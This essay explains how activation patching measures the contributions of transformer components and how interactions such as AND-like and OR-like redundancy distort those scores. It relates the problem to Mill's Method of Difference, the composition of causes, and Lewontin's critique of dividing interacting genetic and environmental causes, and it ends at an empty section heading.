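# Separating the contributions of interacting components to a neural network's output

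## What it means to separate the contributions of a network's parts

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through many connected parts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, want to know which parts matter for a given behaviour, and usually how much each one matters. They commonly change one part and record the resulting difference in the output as that part's contribution. This works well when each part has the same effect regardless of the state of the others. When one part's effect depends on the state of another, the recorded differences can add up to more or less than the whole effect, or even to zero.

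Most research on this problem concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Here, a component is any part of a network whose output a researcher can record and replace.

### Sums inside a transformer

A transformer takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. It first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through alternating attention and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. An MLP layer processes each position separately, using many small units called neurons. The last step converts the final vector into logits.

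Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe everything between the first step and the last as a running sum. No layer overwrites the vector. Each takes the current vector as its input and adds its own output to it, and the total that builds up in this way is the residual stream. The heads inside one layer also add. Textbook descriptions stack the heads' results and multiply the stack by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into one block per head and show that the layer's output equals the plain sum of the heads' separate outputs. If x is the stream before a pair of layers with n heads, then

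z = x + h1(x) + h2(x) + … + hn(x)

x′ = z + MLP(z)

where z is the stream after the heads have added their outputs and x′ is the stream after the MLP layer has added its own.

For the last step of the computation, each component's contribution is nearly the same as its term in the sum. The usual measure of success is the logit difference, the score for the right answer minus the score for a chosen wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that it is a mostly linear function of the stream, so a researcher can read off what each term adds to it directly. Earlier steps are harder to separate because the MLP layer, in the second line of the formula, applies a nonlinear function to the total z, as do the attention heads of the next layer. What the MLP layer adds in response to the first head's output may therefore depend on what the second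 head put into the same total. Part of a head's effect on the answer passes through these later computations, whose results are not separated by head.

### Activation patching

To measure a component's whole effect, including what later layers do with its output, researchers intervene on a running network. In activation patching, they run the network on one input but replace a component's output with the one it produced on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the clean input "The Colosseum is in", which a language model should complete with "Rome", and the corrupted input "The Louvre is in". The clean input produces the behaviour under study, and the corrupted input is a changed version used for comparison. The researcher runs the network on the Louvre prompt and saves its components' outputs, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one component's output replaced by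 its saved Louvre output. All later layers compute as usual from the altered stream. If the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" falls, the component played some part in the answer. A sweep repeats this test for every component of interest.

Patching always measures a component's contribution to the difference in the model's output between two inputs, so the choice of corrupted input, which serves as the baseline, determines what the experiment can detect. Both prompts above are English sentences about where a landmark stands. A component that deals only with English grammar will have much the same output on both, so patching it changes almost nothing, even if the model needs it to perform well. If the Louvre prompt were replaced with an Italian sentence about the Colosseum, the same procedure would locate the parts that track the language of the text.

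Patching can be done in two directions. A researcher can start from the clean run and set one component to its corrupted value, and the resulting loss of output is the noising effect. The researcher can also start from the corrupted run and set one component to its clean value, and the resulting gain is the denoising effect. Noising tests whether the component was necessary for the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it was sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda call it "an important and underrated point" that the two are not symmetric.

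Researchers usually use the scores from such tests to search for a circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a sparse set of components and connections that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. ACDC, an automated method described in the paper, finds circuits by repeatedly deleting the connections with the smallest patching effect. A misleading score can therefore lead researchers to wrongly include a component in the explanation or leave it out.

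### Two parts, four runs

An example with two parts, A and B, can show how the scores can mislead. Suppose each part can be set to its clean value ("on") or its corrupted value ("off"). This gives four possible runs, with outputs Y(both), Y(A only), Y(B only) and Y(neither). The noising effect of A is Y(both) − Y(B only), since noising switches A off while B stays on. The denoising effect of A is Y(A only) − Y(neither).

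If A makes the same difference in both states of B, these two numbers agree. If they disagree, the amount by which they do so is the interaction:

interaction = Y(both) − Y(A only) − Y(B only) + Y(neither)

This formula is the noising effect of A minus its denoising effect. It treats A and B alike, so it also gives the noising effect of B minus its denoising effect. When the result is zero, the parts are additive, meaning their joint effect equals the sum of the effects each has alone.

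Three small networks show the possibilities. Each has two parts, A and B, that can be on (1) or off (0). In SUM, the output is 6A + 4B. In AND, it is 10 if both parts are on and 0 otherwise. In OR, it is 10 if at least one part is on and 0 otherwise.

| | SUM | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(both) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Y(A only) | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Y(B only) | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Y(neither) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noising effect of A | 6 | 10 | 0 |
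| Noising effect of B | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Denoising effect of A | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Denoising effect of B | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Interaction | 0 | +10 | −10 |
| Sum of the noising effects | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Sum of the denoising effects | 10 | 0 | 20 |

All three networks output 10 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, so there are 10 units to account for in each. In SUM, A contributes 6 and B contributes 4, whether the researcher uses noising or denoising. In AND, switching off either part reduces the output to 0, so each part has a noising effect of 10 and together they seem to contribute 20. In OR, switching off one part changes nothing because the other keeps the output at 10. Both noising effects are therefore 0, and a researcher who ranks parts by noising effect would discard both, even though they are the only parts that matter. Denoising produces the opposite errors, with effects that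 total 0 in AND and 20 in OR.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) conclude that circuit searches using noising can recover all the parts of SUMs (which they call ADDER gates) and ANDs, but not all the parts of ORs. Searches using denoising can recover all the parts of SUMs and ORs, but not all the parts of ANDs. They add that most existing search methods rely on noising, so redundant parts are the most likely to be missed.

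In a real network, A interacts with more than one other component. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces B with a component's whole bypass, meaning all the routes by which information gets past it to later layers. The four runs then work as before. The paper calls the noising effect the natural indirect effect and the denoising effect the pure indirect effect. When several components are removed at once, it also uses the cross-interaction, which is the effect of removing them together minus the sum of their separate noising effects. In the two-part table, this is the interaction with its sign reversed. For AND it is −10, because the noising effects sum to 20 but removing both parts lowers the output by only 10.

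### How close real networks come to these cases

Heimersheim and Nanda expect AND where one component depends on another earlier in the network, and OR where components do the same job in parallel. Indirect object identification, a much-studied task, has examples of both. In this task, a text mentions two people, say Matthew and Robert, and ends with "Robert gave a ring to", so the right next word is "Matthew". *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) describes a circuit for this task in which some heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice, others use this to produce a signal against attending to that name, and "mover" heads copy the name that remains. This resembles AND because the mover heads need the signal to pick the right name, and the signal has little effect without the mover heads.

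The best-known case of redundancy comes from the same task. When researchers disable the main mover heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, certain backup heads take over part of their function. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures how removing these heads affects the model's margin for the right name, which is 2.57 in the intact network. Removing all eleven main and backup heads together lowers the margin by 1.30, but the effects of removing them one at a time sum to only 0.67. The effects were approximately additive for a random set of eleven heads, so the mismatch is specific to this group.

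These figures lie between SUM, where the two numbers would agree, and OR, where the separate effects would sum to nothing. Partial redundancy may well be the normal case. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components restored about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, a component that adds 10 would show a noising effect of 3, which understates its contribution but is still detectable. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares the pure OR case to two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so testing one rock at a time finds no cause. Mueller argues that redundancy in neural networks makes this problem, which philosophers call overdetermination, a real danger for single-component tests. But he concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated the strict form in large language models, where several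 causes of one effect more often each add a measurable amount.

Treating a component as either on or off is also a simplification, because its output is a quantity and "off" can mean many different values. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places every intervention on a single scale, where the component's clean value is +1, its value on the opposite input is −1, and the midpoint between them is 0. Two common ways of disabling a component are to set it to zero or to its average over a dataset. Their positions on the scale vary from prompt to prompt, and the researcher does not choose them.

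The strength of the intervention affects the interaction as well as the separate effects. For example, suppose a smooth version of AND outputs 10 × A × B, and "off" means 0.5 instead of 0. The four runs now give 10, 5, 5 and 2.5. The noising effect of A is 5 instead of the 10 found with full removal, its denoising effect is 2.5 instead of 0, and the interaction is 2.5 instead of 10. Since the network is the same in both experiments, any statement about how strongly two parts interact needs to include the two inputs or settings being compared.

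### Five views and three disputed points

Researchers agree on the arithmetic of the four runs, but they hold five main views on what someone should report as the contribution of A when the interaction is not zero.

- Interacting causes have no separate shares: in the AND case, the question of how much of the 10 came from A has no answer.
- Interactions are effects in their own right, and a researcher should measure and report them next to the separate ones, so that AND comes out as 0 for A, 0 for B and 10 for the two in combination.
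- A researcher can isolate contributions by route, following each path (one chain of connections from the input, through particular components, to the output), for instance with path patching, which lets a change reach only a chosen later component.
- A good method divides the interaction among the parts so that their contributions sum exactly to the change in output from the baseline, a property known as completeness; an even division gives A and B 5 each in AND, and also in OR.
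- Near one particular input a network is close enough to additive that separate effects can stand as they are, provided the changes are small.

Experiments on real networks bear on these views in two ways. They test whether a component's score depends on its context, the state of all the other components during the test. In AND, the effect of A is 10 in one context and 0 in the other, and if trained networks often behave like that, a score without its context describes very little. They also test whether separate scores predict what happens when a researcher removes several components together. Circuit research relies heavily on this, since it often picks components by their individual scores and then checks the result by disabling everything else at once.

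The remaining dispute is about how to search for interactions. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, which a researcher could test, but they also form about 2 × 10^43 subsets, which is far too many. Mueller holds that only a test of all combinations guarantees finding the full mechanism behind a behaviour, and that such a test is infeasible. The practical question is therefore whether a procedure that needs fewer tests can find the interactions that matter.

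## Mill on joint effects and the limits of changing one cause at a time

Activation patching compares two runs of a network that differ in the state of one component. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill analysed comparisons of this form in *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive*, first published in 1843. He explained what such a comparison proves about a cause, and why he expected it to fail in most cases where many causes contribute to one effect. Much of his argument applies to networks, although some cases he thought hard are easy there, and vice versa.

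### The Method of Difference

Mill uses capital letters for circumstances and small letters for the effects that follow. Suppose the effects a, b and c follow when A, B and C are present, and only b and c follow when B and C are present without A. The two cases differ only in A, so A must be causally connected to a. Mill calls this the Method of Difference. His example is a man shot through the heart. The man was healthy a moment before, and nothing changed except the wound, so we conclude that the shot killed him.

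The two cases must match in every circumstance that could matter, except one. Such pairs seldom occur naturally, but an experimenter can make one by quickly introducing a single definite change into a familiar situation. Patching meets this condition better than almost any experiment of Mill's time could, because the weights and the input stay the same and every later difference follows from the one replaced output. Mill also warns that the means of making the change, instead of the change itself, may have produced the effect, and this doubt still applies to patching. For example, setting a component's output to zero may give later layers a vector unlike any that occurs in normal use, which may itself cause the loss of output.

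The conclusion is weaker than "A causes a", because Mill allows that the cause may be A alone or A together with other circumstances that were present. In Book III, chapter 10 of *A System of Logic*, he says again that A was either the cause of a or "an indispensable portion of its cause". The AND network, which outputs 10 only if both of its parts are on, shows why he needs the second option. Switching off A lowers the output from 10 to 0. The same would happen in a network where A produced all 10 units and B did nothing. In both networks, the test shows that the output depended on A, but not whether it also depended on B.

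In *Mill's Methods of Induction*, Mackie (1967) works out how much the comparison proves under different assumptions. If a researcher assumes that the cause is a single factor acting alone, one pair of cases can identify it completely. If the cause may also be a combination of factors, or one of several alternatives, the same pair shows only that the differing factor is a necessary part of some sufficient condition. Dipping hot iron into water makes it harder than an identical piece left undipped, but the earlier heating and hammering may be needed as well. To find the complete condition this way, a researcher has to observe all 2ⁿ combinations of n factors being present or absent.

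Mackie also considers effects that vary in quantity, as effects in a network usually do. Suppose the effect measures x1 with A present and x2 without it. A researcher can attribute the difference, x1 − x2, to A alone only by assuming that the factors are additive. Otherwise, A produces that difference only in combination with the other factors present. A noising effect is this kind of difference, so anyone who treats it as the component's own contribution assumes that the component does not interact with the rest.

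### Plurality of causes

At the start of chapter 10, Mill drops two earlier simplifying assumptions, that each effect has only one possible cause and that we can tell the effects of different causes apart. He calls the failure of the first assumption the plurality of causes. The effect a may come from A on one occasion and from B on another, as heat may come from the sun, friction or electricity.

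Plurality of causes weakens Mill's Method of Agreement, which looks for the one circumstance shared by all cases of an effect. If two great artists share only one thing in their upbringing, it need not explain their talent, because each artist's talent may have a different cause. Mill claims that the Method of Difference does not have this weakness. If adding A to B and C brings about a, then A was needed on this occasion, even if something else may produce a on other occasions. He adds that one positive and one negative case are still enough.

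This is right when the test has a positive result. In the OR network, either part alone gives the full output of 10. If both parts are off and a researcher switches on A, the output rises from 0 to 10, and the fact that B could also have produced the output casts no doubt on the result. But if both parts are on and the researcher switches off A, the output stays at 10. The method requires a case in which the effect is absent, as Mackie makes explicit, and here the effect is present both times, so no conclusion about A follows.

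The mistake is to treat a zero as evidence that A is irrelevant. Mill's own basis for the Method of Agreement can lead to it, since he says that whatever we can remove while the phenomenon remains has no lawful connection with it. Much later, in Book VI, he corrects this rule, writing that being able to eliminate a circumstance does not show that it played no part in the instances from which we eliminated it. His claim that two cases are always enough therefore holds only for showing that A matters. To show that A does not matter, a researcher has to test it again with the possible substitutes removed, such as the backup heads of GPT-2 small.

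### Two ways in which causes combine

In *Of the Composition of Causes* (Book III, chapter 6), Mill divides joint effects into two types. The first is mechanical. If one force drives a body north and another drives it east, the body ends up where it would have been had the forces acted one after the other. Mill models the term "composition of causes" on the composition of forces in physics, and uses it wherever causes are additive, meaning that their joint effect equals the sum of their separate effects. The sum can include negative terms. If a stream fills a reservoir while a drain empties it, the level may not change, but each moves as much water as it would have moved alone.

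The second type is chemical. Hydrogen and oxygen combine into water, which shows none of the properties of either gas. The separate effects stop, and the combination follows different laws. Mill calls these laws heteropathic, meaning that they are not compounded of the laws that govern each cause separately. Someone who knows what each mechanical force does alone can calculate what any combination of them will do, but in chemistry, at least as Mill knew it, someone had to try a combination to find out what it would do.

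The same things can combine in both ways at once. The weight of water equals the weight of the hydrogen and oxygen in it, even though its other properties are new. Similarly, the outputs of attention heads add exactly in the residual stream, but their effects on the layers that read from the stream need not add. Mill also observes that heteropathic laws can themselves compose. If A and B form an AND, a third part C may still add its own effect to the pair's, and a researcher could then treat the pair as one cause in an additive system.

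Whether causes compose can also depend on their quantity. Mill imagines a certain amount of heat that expands a body, while twice as much melts it and three times as much decomposes it. The doubled heat consists of two equal amounts, so causes of the same kind can compose up to a point and then stop. Likewise, even if small changes to a component's output have proportional effects, removing the component entirely may have a quite different effect.

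AND and OR do not fit well into either of Mill's types. They are not compositions of causes, because the separate effects do not sum to the joint one. They also differ from chemistry as Mill describes it, where the joint effect not only departs from the sum but is visibly a different kind of thing. A researcher who records a logit difference gets a number on the same scale whether the parts add or interact, and cannot tell from that number alone which happened.

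### Why Mill thought the additive case harder

In chapter 10, Mill writes that the mechanical case is by far the more frequent and that it "eludes the grasp of our experimental methods". He considers the chemical case open to experiment, even though that is the case in which the parts interact.

His reason is that a chemical effect is easy to notice. Nobody can overlook water or confuse it with hydrogen, so a chemist can study it like any other substance and look for the conditions that produce it. Often the product can even be turned back into its causes. Lavoisier heated mercury in a closed vessel of air and obtained a red powder, then heated the powder more strongly and recovered the mercury along with a gas that supported life and flame. The difficulties are practical, such as obtaining the right combination to begin with. Mill says that nobody could have predicted water by studying hydrogen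 and oxygen separately, and that "a specific experiment on the two combined" is necessary. He makes an exception for the mind, where simple feelings may merge into a complex emotion that nobody can separate into its parts. In that case, the investigator has to try different combinations of feelings.

Additive effects, by contrast, can't be seen separately in the total. Mill represents them as a series of terms such as a, −½b, −b and 2b, some of which cancel while the rest merge into one sum. A body held still by two equal and opposite forces looks the same as a body on which no force acts. Mill uses the term "intermixture of effects" for any case in which several causes contribute to one effect. The term covers both of his types, but the difficulties he associates with it come mainly from additive causes.

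Intermixture is therefore not the same thing as interaction in the modern sense. Mackie uses the phrase for causes that work only in conjunction and contrasts them with additive ones, although he says only that this is at least part of what Mill meant. A small network can show the difference. In CANCEL, A adds 10 to the output and B subtracts 10:

| | CANCEL |
|---|---|
| Y(both) | 0 |
| Y(A only) | 10 |
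| Y(B only) | −10 |
| Y(neither) | 0 |
| Noising effect of A | 10 |
| Noising effect of B | −10 |
| Interaction | 0 |

Suppose A adds 10 units to the output and B subtracts 10, with no interaction between them, so their total effect is 0. Patching can separate these effects because a researcher can remove A while leaving B unchanged and measure the full 10 units, even though Mill thought this kind of case the hardest. Cancelling paths also occur in trained networks. One-at-a-time tests go wrong on AND and OR, which are closer to the case that Mill thought open to experiment. This is consistent with Mill's view, because he recommended experiments on the causes in combination for that case, and a one-at-a-time sweep never varies two components together.

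### Laws as tendencies

Additive causes can cancel, so a law that describes what happens will often seem to have exceptions. Mill concludes that laws should describe tendencies. For example, all heavy bodies tend to fall, even a balloon, because the air that holds it up does not stop gravity from acting on it. He insists that a tendency is more than what would happen if nothing interfered, because the cause produces its full effect even while something else offsets it.

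Mill supports this with the example of a three-ton body pulled upwards by a force of one ton. The body does not move, so the force seems to do nothing. But if wind or water adds slightly more than two tons of upward force, the body rises, which it would not have done without the original force. The body also weighs one ton less on a scale while the original force acts on it. An observer can therefore detect the force's contribution by adding another force or by measuring weight instead of movement.

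Mill does not mention that the forces in his example are additive when measured in tons but behave like AND when the measure is whether the body rises. Neither force lifts it alone, but the two together do. The same can happen in a network. In SUM, A contributes 6 and B contributes 4. If a researcher records only whether the output exceeds 7, neither part reaches that threshold alone but both together do, so the parts seem to interact. Whether two causes are additive thus depends partly on the scale used to measure the effect.

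A statement such as "this component adds 6 to the score" describes a tendency in Mill's sense only if the component adds 6 in every context. A component in AND adds no constant amount, so it has no such tendency. Schmidt-Petri (2008) argues that Mill uses the language of tendencies only for mechanical composition, and so can't be cited as an authority for applying it to causes in general. Mill's wording is sometimes broader, as when he says that all laws of causation need to be stated as tendencies. But his argument for this relies on causes that continue to have their full effect while others counteract them, which supports Schmidt-Petri's reading. Schmidt-Petri also calls the mechanical cases relatively rare, which contradicts Mill's statement that they are the more frequent.

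### Medicine and trade

To show how observation and experiment fail, Mill asks whether mercury cures a given disease. An observer might check whether patients who recovered had taken mercury. But recovery depends on many influences, each usually small. Some patients recover without mercury because the other influences are strong enough, and some do not recover with it because those influences are too weak. At best, hospital records will show slightly more recoveries among those who took it.

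Mill thinks that deliberately giving patients mercury fails as an experiment too. A good experiment requires that we know the surrounding circumstances, and that we either exclude other causes of the same effect or know how much to subtract for them. We can meet neither requirement with a living patient. We can't simply compare the patient before and after treatment, because the other causes keep working in the meantime. Nor can we compare two patients, since no two are alike in everything except the mercury, and we could not tell if they were. To subtract the other influences, we would have to know how much each contributes, which is the problem we set out to solve. Mill makes exceptions for a few remedies, such as quinine, whose effects are strong enough to detect despite the other causes.

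Statisticians later found ways around much of this. Random assignment balances unknown causes between two groups of patients, on average, so the groups can stand in for Mill's matched pair. Factorial experiments vary several causes at once.

Mill applies the same reasoning to politics in Book VI, chapter 7. Suppose we want to know whether protective tariffs make a nation rich. The Method of Difference requires two nations that are alike in resources, people, habits and laws, and differ only in their tariffs. Mill thinks no such pair could exist, even in principle. A nation's trade policy results from its position, interests and opinions, so two nations that were alike in everything else would have the same tariffs.

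Mill then tries a weaker comparison, between one protectionist nation and two free-trading ones that each share some of its other advantages. If the protectionist nation is the richest, it may combine advantages that the other two have separately. He also rejects subtracting the effects of all known causes and attributing the remainder to the tariff, because we can never subtract every cause but one. Yet he says in the same chapter that the composition of causes is the universal law in society. In his view, experiments on nations would therefore fail even though the causes are additive.

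Most of these obstacles are absent from a neural network. A researcher can run the same input as often as necessary, record every component's output and restore the original state afterwards. Mill's point about tariffs still has a parallel, because a component's output depends on earlier components just as a tariff depends on a nation's circumstances, so two ordinary inputs will hardly ever produce different outputs in one component alone. Patching avoids this problem by setting the component's output directly, whatever the earlier components are doing. The researcher must still know how the other causes affect the result, as Mill required, and interaction makes this problem harder than he supposed. If the components' effects add, the states of the other components cannot change A's effect and the researcher can ignore them, but if the components interact, even a perfectly controlled test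 gives A's effect in only one context.

### Deduction followed by verification

Mill rejects direct experiment for mixed causes and turns to the deductive method, which he describes in *A System of Logic*, Book III, chapter 11. It has three steps. The first is induction, in which the investigator finds the law of each cause separately, if possible in cases where it acts alone. Nobody could have discovered the laws of motion by watching bodies held at rest by opposing forces. The second is ratiocination, or calculating what the causes will do together. This can be extremely hard even when the laws are known, as with three bodies that attract one another by gravity. The third is verification, or comparing the calculated result with what happens.

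Mill raises an objection to his own proposal. If many unknown causes spoil an experiment, they should spoil a calculation just as badly, since we may leave some of them out or get their laws wrong. He accepts that the objection would be unanswerable without verification, and that unverified deductions are little better than guesses. When a predicted effect fails to appear, he requires the investigator to explain what prevented it. Otherwise the theory is imperfect and should not be relied on yet. He also requires some of the test cases to be at least as complex as the cases the theory will be applied to.

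Circuit researchers roughly follow all three steps: they score single components, assume that the scores add up, and remove many components at once to check. By Mill's standard, the assumption fails for the main and backup heads of GPT-2 small, since their separate effects sum to only about half of their joint effect. His rule about complexity also suggests that even if the scores added up for pairs of components, this would not justify adding them up for a whole circuit.

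The method is limited when parts interact, however good the verification, because it assumes that the laws of the separate causes still hold when the causes act together. In AND, someone who studies each part alone finds that neither does anything, and reasons correctly from this to the false conclusion that the two will do nothing together. Verification exposes the error but doesn't supply the missing law, which the investigator has to find by experimenting on the combination, as with water. Mill saw a related obstacle in physiology, where separating the organs of a living body destroys the processes under study. He suspected that physiology might therefore end up less perfect than social science.

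### Do the separate effects exist?

Mill says that when forces combine, each has its full effect. The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright denies this in *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?* (1983). Two bodies with both mass and electric charge attract each other by gravity and also attract or repel each other electrically. The law of gravitation gives one force and Coulomb's law gives another, but in her view only the combined force occurs. We add the two forces when we calculate, but "Nature does not 'add' forces", she writes. A body that travels north-east at no point travels due north. On her reading of Mill, a body pulled in opposite directions by two equal forces has been caused to move several feet to the left and several feet to the right, even though it stays where it is.

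Cartwright argues that explanation by composition of causes works only if each law has the same content in combination as it has alone. But to be true of the combined case, a law would have to describe the effect that actually occurs, which differs from the effect the cause has alone. She concludes that the laws can be true or explanatory, but not both. She considers reading them as statements about the powers that bodies have, much like Mill's tendencies, but finds no satisfactory account of what such powers are.

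Lewis Creary replied that there are two kinds of law. Laws of influence, such as the law of gravitation, state which forces are present, and laws of action state what results when they combine. On this account the law of gravitation is true of charged bodies, because it describes only the gravitational force and not the total. Cartwright finds this plausible for many explanations but objects that general laws of action are rare. Mechanics has one, the addition of forces, but most fields do not. In a mixture of liquids, for instance, differences in concentration and in temperature both cause a flow. Physicists have a formula for the combined effect, but it does not extend to other combinations of causes. Her objection limits what anyone can predict from Creary's laws of influence, but it does not show that those laws are false, since an influence can be present even if no general rule gives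 the result of combining it with others.

Massin defends the addition of forces more directly in *The Composition of Forces*, arguing that nature does add forces and that component and resultant forces are both real. On his account, the resultant consists of the component forces that do not counteract each other. Equal and opposite pulls counteract each other completely, so the body stays still although both forces exist. This removes the absurdity in Cartwright's example, because each pull can be real without producing a movement of several feet.

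Cartwright's doubt about whether the parts are real does not apply to the sum of attention head vectors in a transformer. A researcher can record each head's vector before the network adds it to the others, so the parts exist as plainly as the sum does. Her objection to Creary applies much better, because addition only describes how the vectors combine in the residual stream, and no equally general rule gives their joint effect on the answer.

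## The view that interacting causes have no separate shares

Some biologists and philosophers hold that when causes interact, the result can't be divided into an amount due to each. They think such amounts don't exist, not just that they are hard to measure. In the same way, the 10 units of output in AND do not consist of some units from A and others from B. Much of the argument over this view concerns genes and environment, which act together in every living thing.

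### Bricks and mortar

The geneticist Richard Lewontin, in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974), accepts that we can often find out which of several alternative causes produced a result. For example, a doctor may be able to tell whether a patient's disorder comes from one rare gene or from many common genes acting together with the environment. But Lewontin objects to dividing a single result among causes that all took part in it. If they interact, he writes, it is "conceptually impossible to assign quantitative values to the causes" of an individual event.

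Lewontin gives the example of two men who build a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks, because he would have laid them whatever the other man did. But if one man only prepares mortar for the other to build with, the volumes of mortar and bricks are an absurd measure of what each contributed, because neither man would have built any part of the wall alone. Lewontin thinks it even more absurd to split a man's height into inches from his genes and inches from his environment.

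A similar mistake is possible with a transformer. The length of the vector that an attention head adds to the residual stream is like the volume of mortar. It measures what the head puts in, but not how much of the answer came from that head once later layers have combined its output with other components' outputs.

### One table of plant heights, worked twice

Suppose a gardener grows two genotypes of a plant in two soils. The table gives invented heights in centimetres for two versions of the experiment, which differ only in the height of genotype 2 in rich soil.

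| | Additive | Interacting |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype 1, poor soil | 40 | 40 |
| Genotype 1, rich soil | 60 | 60 |
| Genotype 2, poor soil | 50 | 50 |
| Genotype 2, rich soil | 70 | 100 |
| Gain from genotype 2 in poor soil | 10 | 10 |
| Gain from genotype 2 in rich soil | 10 | 40 |
| Gain from rich soil for genotype 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Gain from rich soil for genotype 2 | 20 | 50 |
| Interaction | 0 | 30 |

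In the additive version, genotype 2 adds 10 cm in either soil, and rich soil adds 20 cm to either genotype. Someone who knows these two numbers and the height of the shortest plant can work out the other three heights. In the interacting version, genotype 2 adds 10 cm in poor soil and 40 cm in rich soil, so its effect can't be given as a single number, and the average of 25 cm is wrong for both soils.

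### Making a difference and having a share

People who ask how important a cause was may want to know whether it made a difference in this case, how much difference it made compared with some alternative, or what fraction of the result is due to it. These questions are easy to confuse because their answers match when causes are additive. The answers no longer match for the 100 cm plant in the interacting version.

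The plant's genotype made a difference, since a plant of genotype 1 in the same soil would have grown to only 60 cm. We can therefore say whether a cause made a difference even when it interacts with others, although the answer may depend on what would have happened otherwise. The philosopher Elliott Sober gives the example of Sherlock Holmes, who shoots Moriarty while Watson stands ready to shoot if Holmes does not. Holmes's shot made all the difference compared with nobody shooting, but none compared with Watson shooting instead. Sober comments that a cause can make no difference and still be a cause. The main mover heads of GPT-2 small are partly similar to Holmes, because backup heads make up for some of their effect when they are removed.

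When genotype and soil interact, a researcher can also say how much difference the genotype made, as long as they name both the alternative genotype and the soil. For example, the genotype added 40 cm compared with genotype 1 in the same soil.

Interaction makes it difficult to say what fraction of the extra height is due to each cause. The 100 cm plant is 60 cm taller than a plant of genotype 1 in poor soil. Changing only its genotype would make it 40 cm shorter, and changing only its soil would make it 50 cm shorter, which adds up to 90 cm rather than 60. Starting from the shortest plant, changing only the genotype adds 10 cm and changing only the soil adds 20 cm, a total of only 30. In the additive version, the tallest plant is 30 cm taller than the shortest, and the separate differences are 10 and 20 cm whichever plant we start from, so a third of the extra height is due to genotype and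 two thirds to soil.

Even then, these are fractions of the extra 30 cm, not of the plant's whole height of 70 cm. The other 40 cm is the height of a plant that also needed both genes and soil, and the table gives no way to divide it. Sober approaches this problem in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988) by asking whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. That question has an answer in classical physics, which has a separate law for each force. There are no such separate laws for a corn plant's height, because neither genes nor environment produce any height without the other. Sober concludes, in a passage quoted by the philosopher Robert Northcott in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006), that "there is no such thing as the way science apportions causal responsibility". Similarly, a patching experiment does not divide whatever its two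 runs have in common.

### Shares of variance

Lewontin's main target is a statistical method that seems to avoid the problem. Instead of asking how much of one plant's height is due to its genes, a statistician asks how much of the variation in a population goes with differences in genotype. The analysis of variance divides each plant's departure from the average height as follows:

Y − m = (G − m) + (E − m) + GE + e

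Here Y is the plant's height, m is the population average, G is the average for plants of the same genotype, and E is the average for plants in the same environment. GE is the part that the sum of these two averages doesn't explain, and e is random error. Squaring each part and averaging over all plants gives its share of the variance. Genotype's share is a measure of heritability.

G and E are averages over a particular population, so the shares change when the population does. Suppose a field contains equal numbers of the two interacting genotypes, with half of each in rich soil. Genotype then accounts for 30% of the variance, soil for 59% and interaction for 11%. If the gardener moves plants until 90% of each genotype are in rich soil, genotype accounts for 72% and soil for 23%, even though each genotype still responds to each soil as before. Soil accounts for less because most plants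 now share the same soil, and genotype accounts for more because it has a larger effect in that soil.

Removing a source of variation can also increase the total variance. In the evenly divided field, the variance is about 519 square centimetres. If the gardener plants only genotype 2, so that only the soil varies, it rises to 625, because genotype 2 responds more strongly to soil. Lewontin concludes from such cases that we cannot tell from a trait's heritability how far a change in environment could alter it. Even a trait with a heritability of 1 may change completely in a new environment. Otherwise, he points out, nobody could treat an inherited disorder of metabolism.

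Additivity removes part of the difficulty. In the additive garden, moving most plants to rich soil still raises genotype's share of the variance from 20% to 41%, but the average difference between the genotypes stays at 10 cm in any field, so a gardener can apply it elsewhere. In the interacting garden, the same move raises the average difference from 25 to 37 cm.

Lewontin therefore examines why people so often assume additivity. Some consider it the simplest hypothesis, which he calls a prejudice. Others defend it as a first approximation, but he replies that this holds only near the population average. Still others cite studies that measured little interaction. That is weak evidence, as the interacting garden shows. When nine tenths of the plants are in rich soil, interaction accounts for only 4% of the variance, even though the effect of genotype is four times as large in one soil as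 in the other. *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis* (2016) makes a similar argument about interactions between genes. Geneticists had dismissed these interactions because they produce mostly additive variance, but the paper shows that other ways of dividing the same genetic variance assign large parts of it to non-additive effects.

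To show that interaction is common in nature, Lewontin plots the survival of fruit fly larvae of many genotypes at three temperatures. A few genotypes survived poorly at all three, but the survival of most varied with temperature, and their curves often crossed. He admits that such evidence is hard to obtain. Because his data come from organisms, they cannot show how often the parts of a trained network interact.

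The dependence on a population does carry over to networks, because researchers often average a component's score over a set of prompts. Suppose A and B form an AND inside a larger network, so that noising A lowers the output by 10 units, but only on prompts where B is on. A's average noising effect is 9 if B is on for nine tenths of the prompts and 1 if B is on for one tenth, although the network is the same. A component that adds 1 unit on every prompt would also average 1, so the score does not distinguish a small constant effect from a large occasional one. To apply A's score to new prompts, a researcher needs to know how often B is on for them, or to record A's effect separately for each state of B.

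### The reply from stated alternatives

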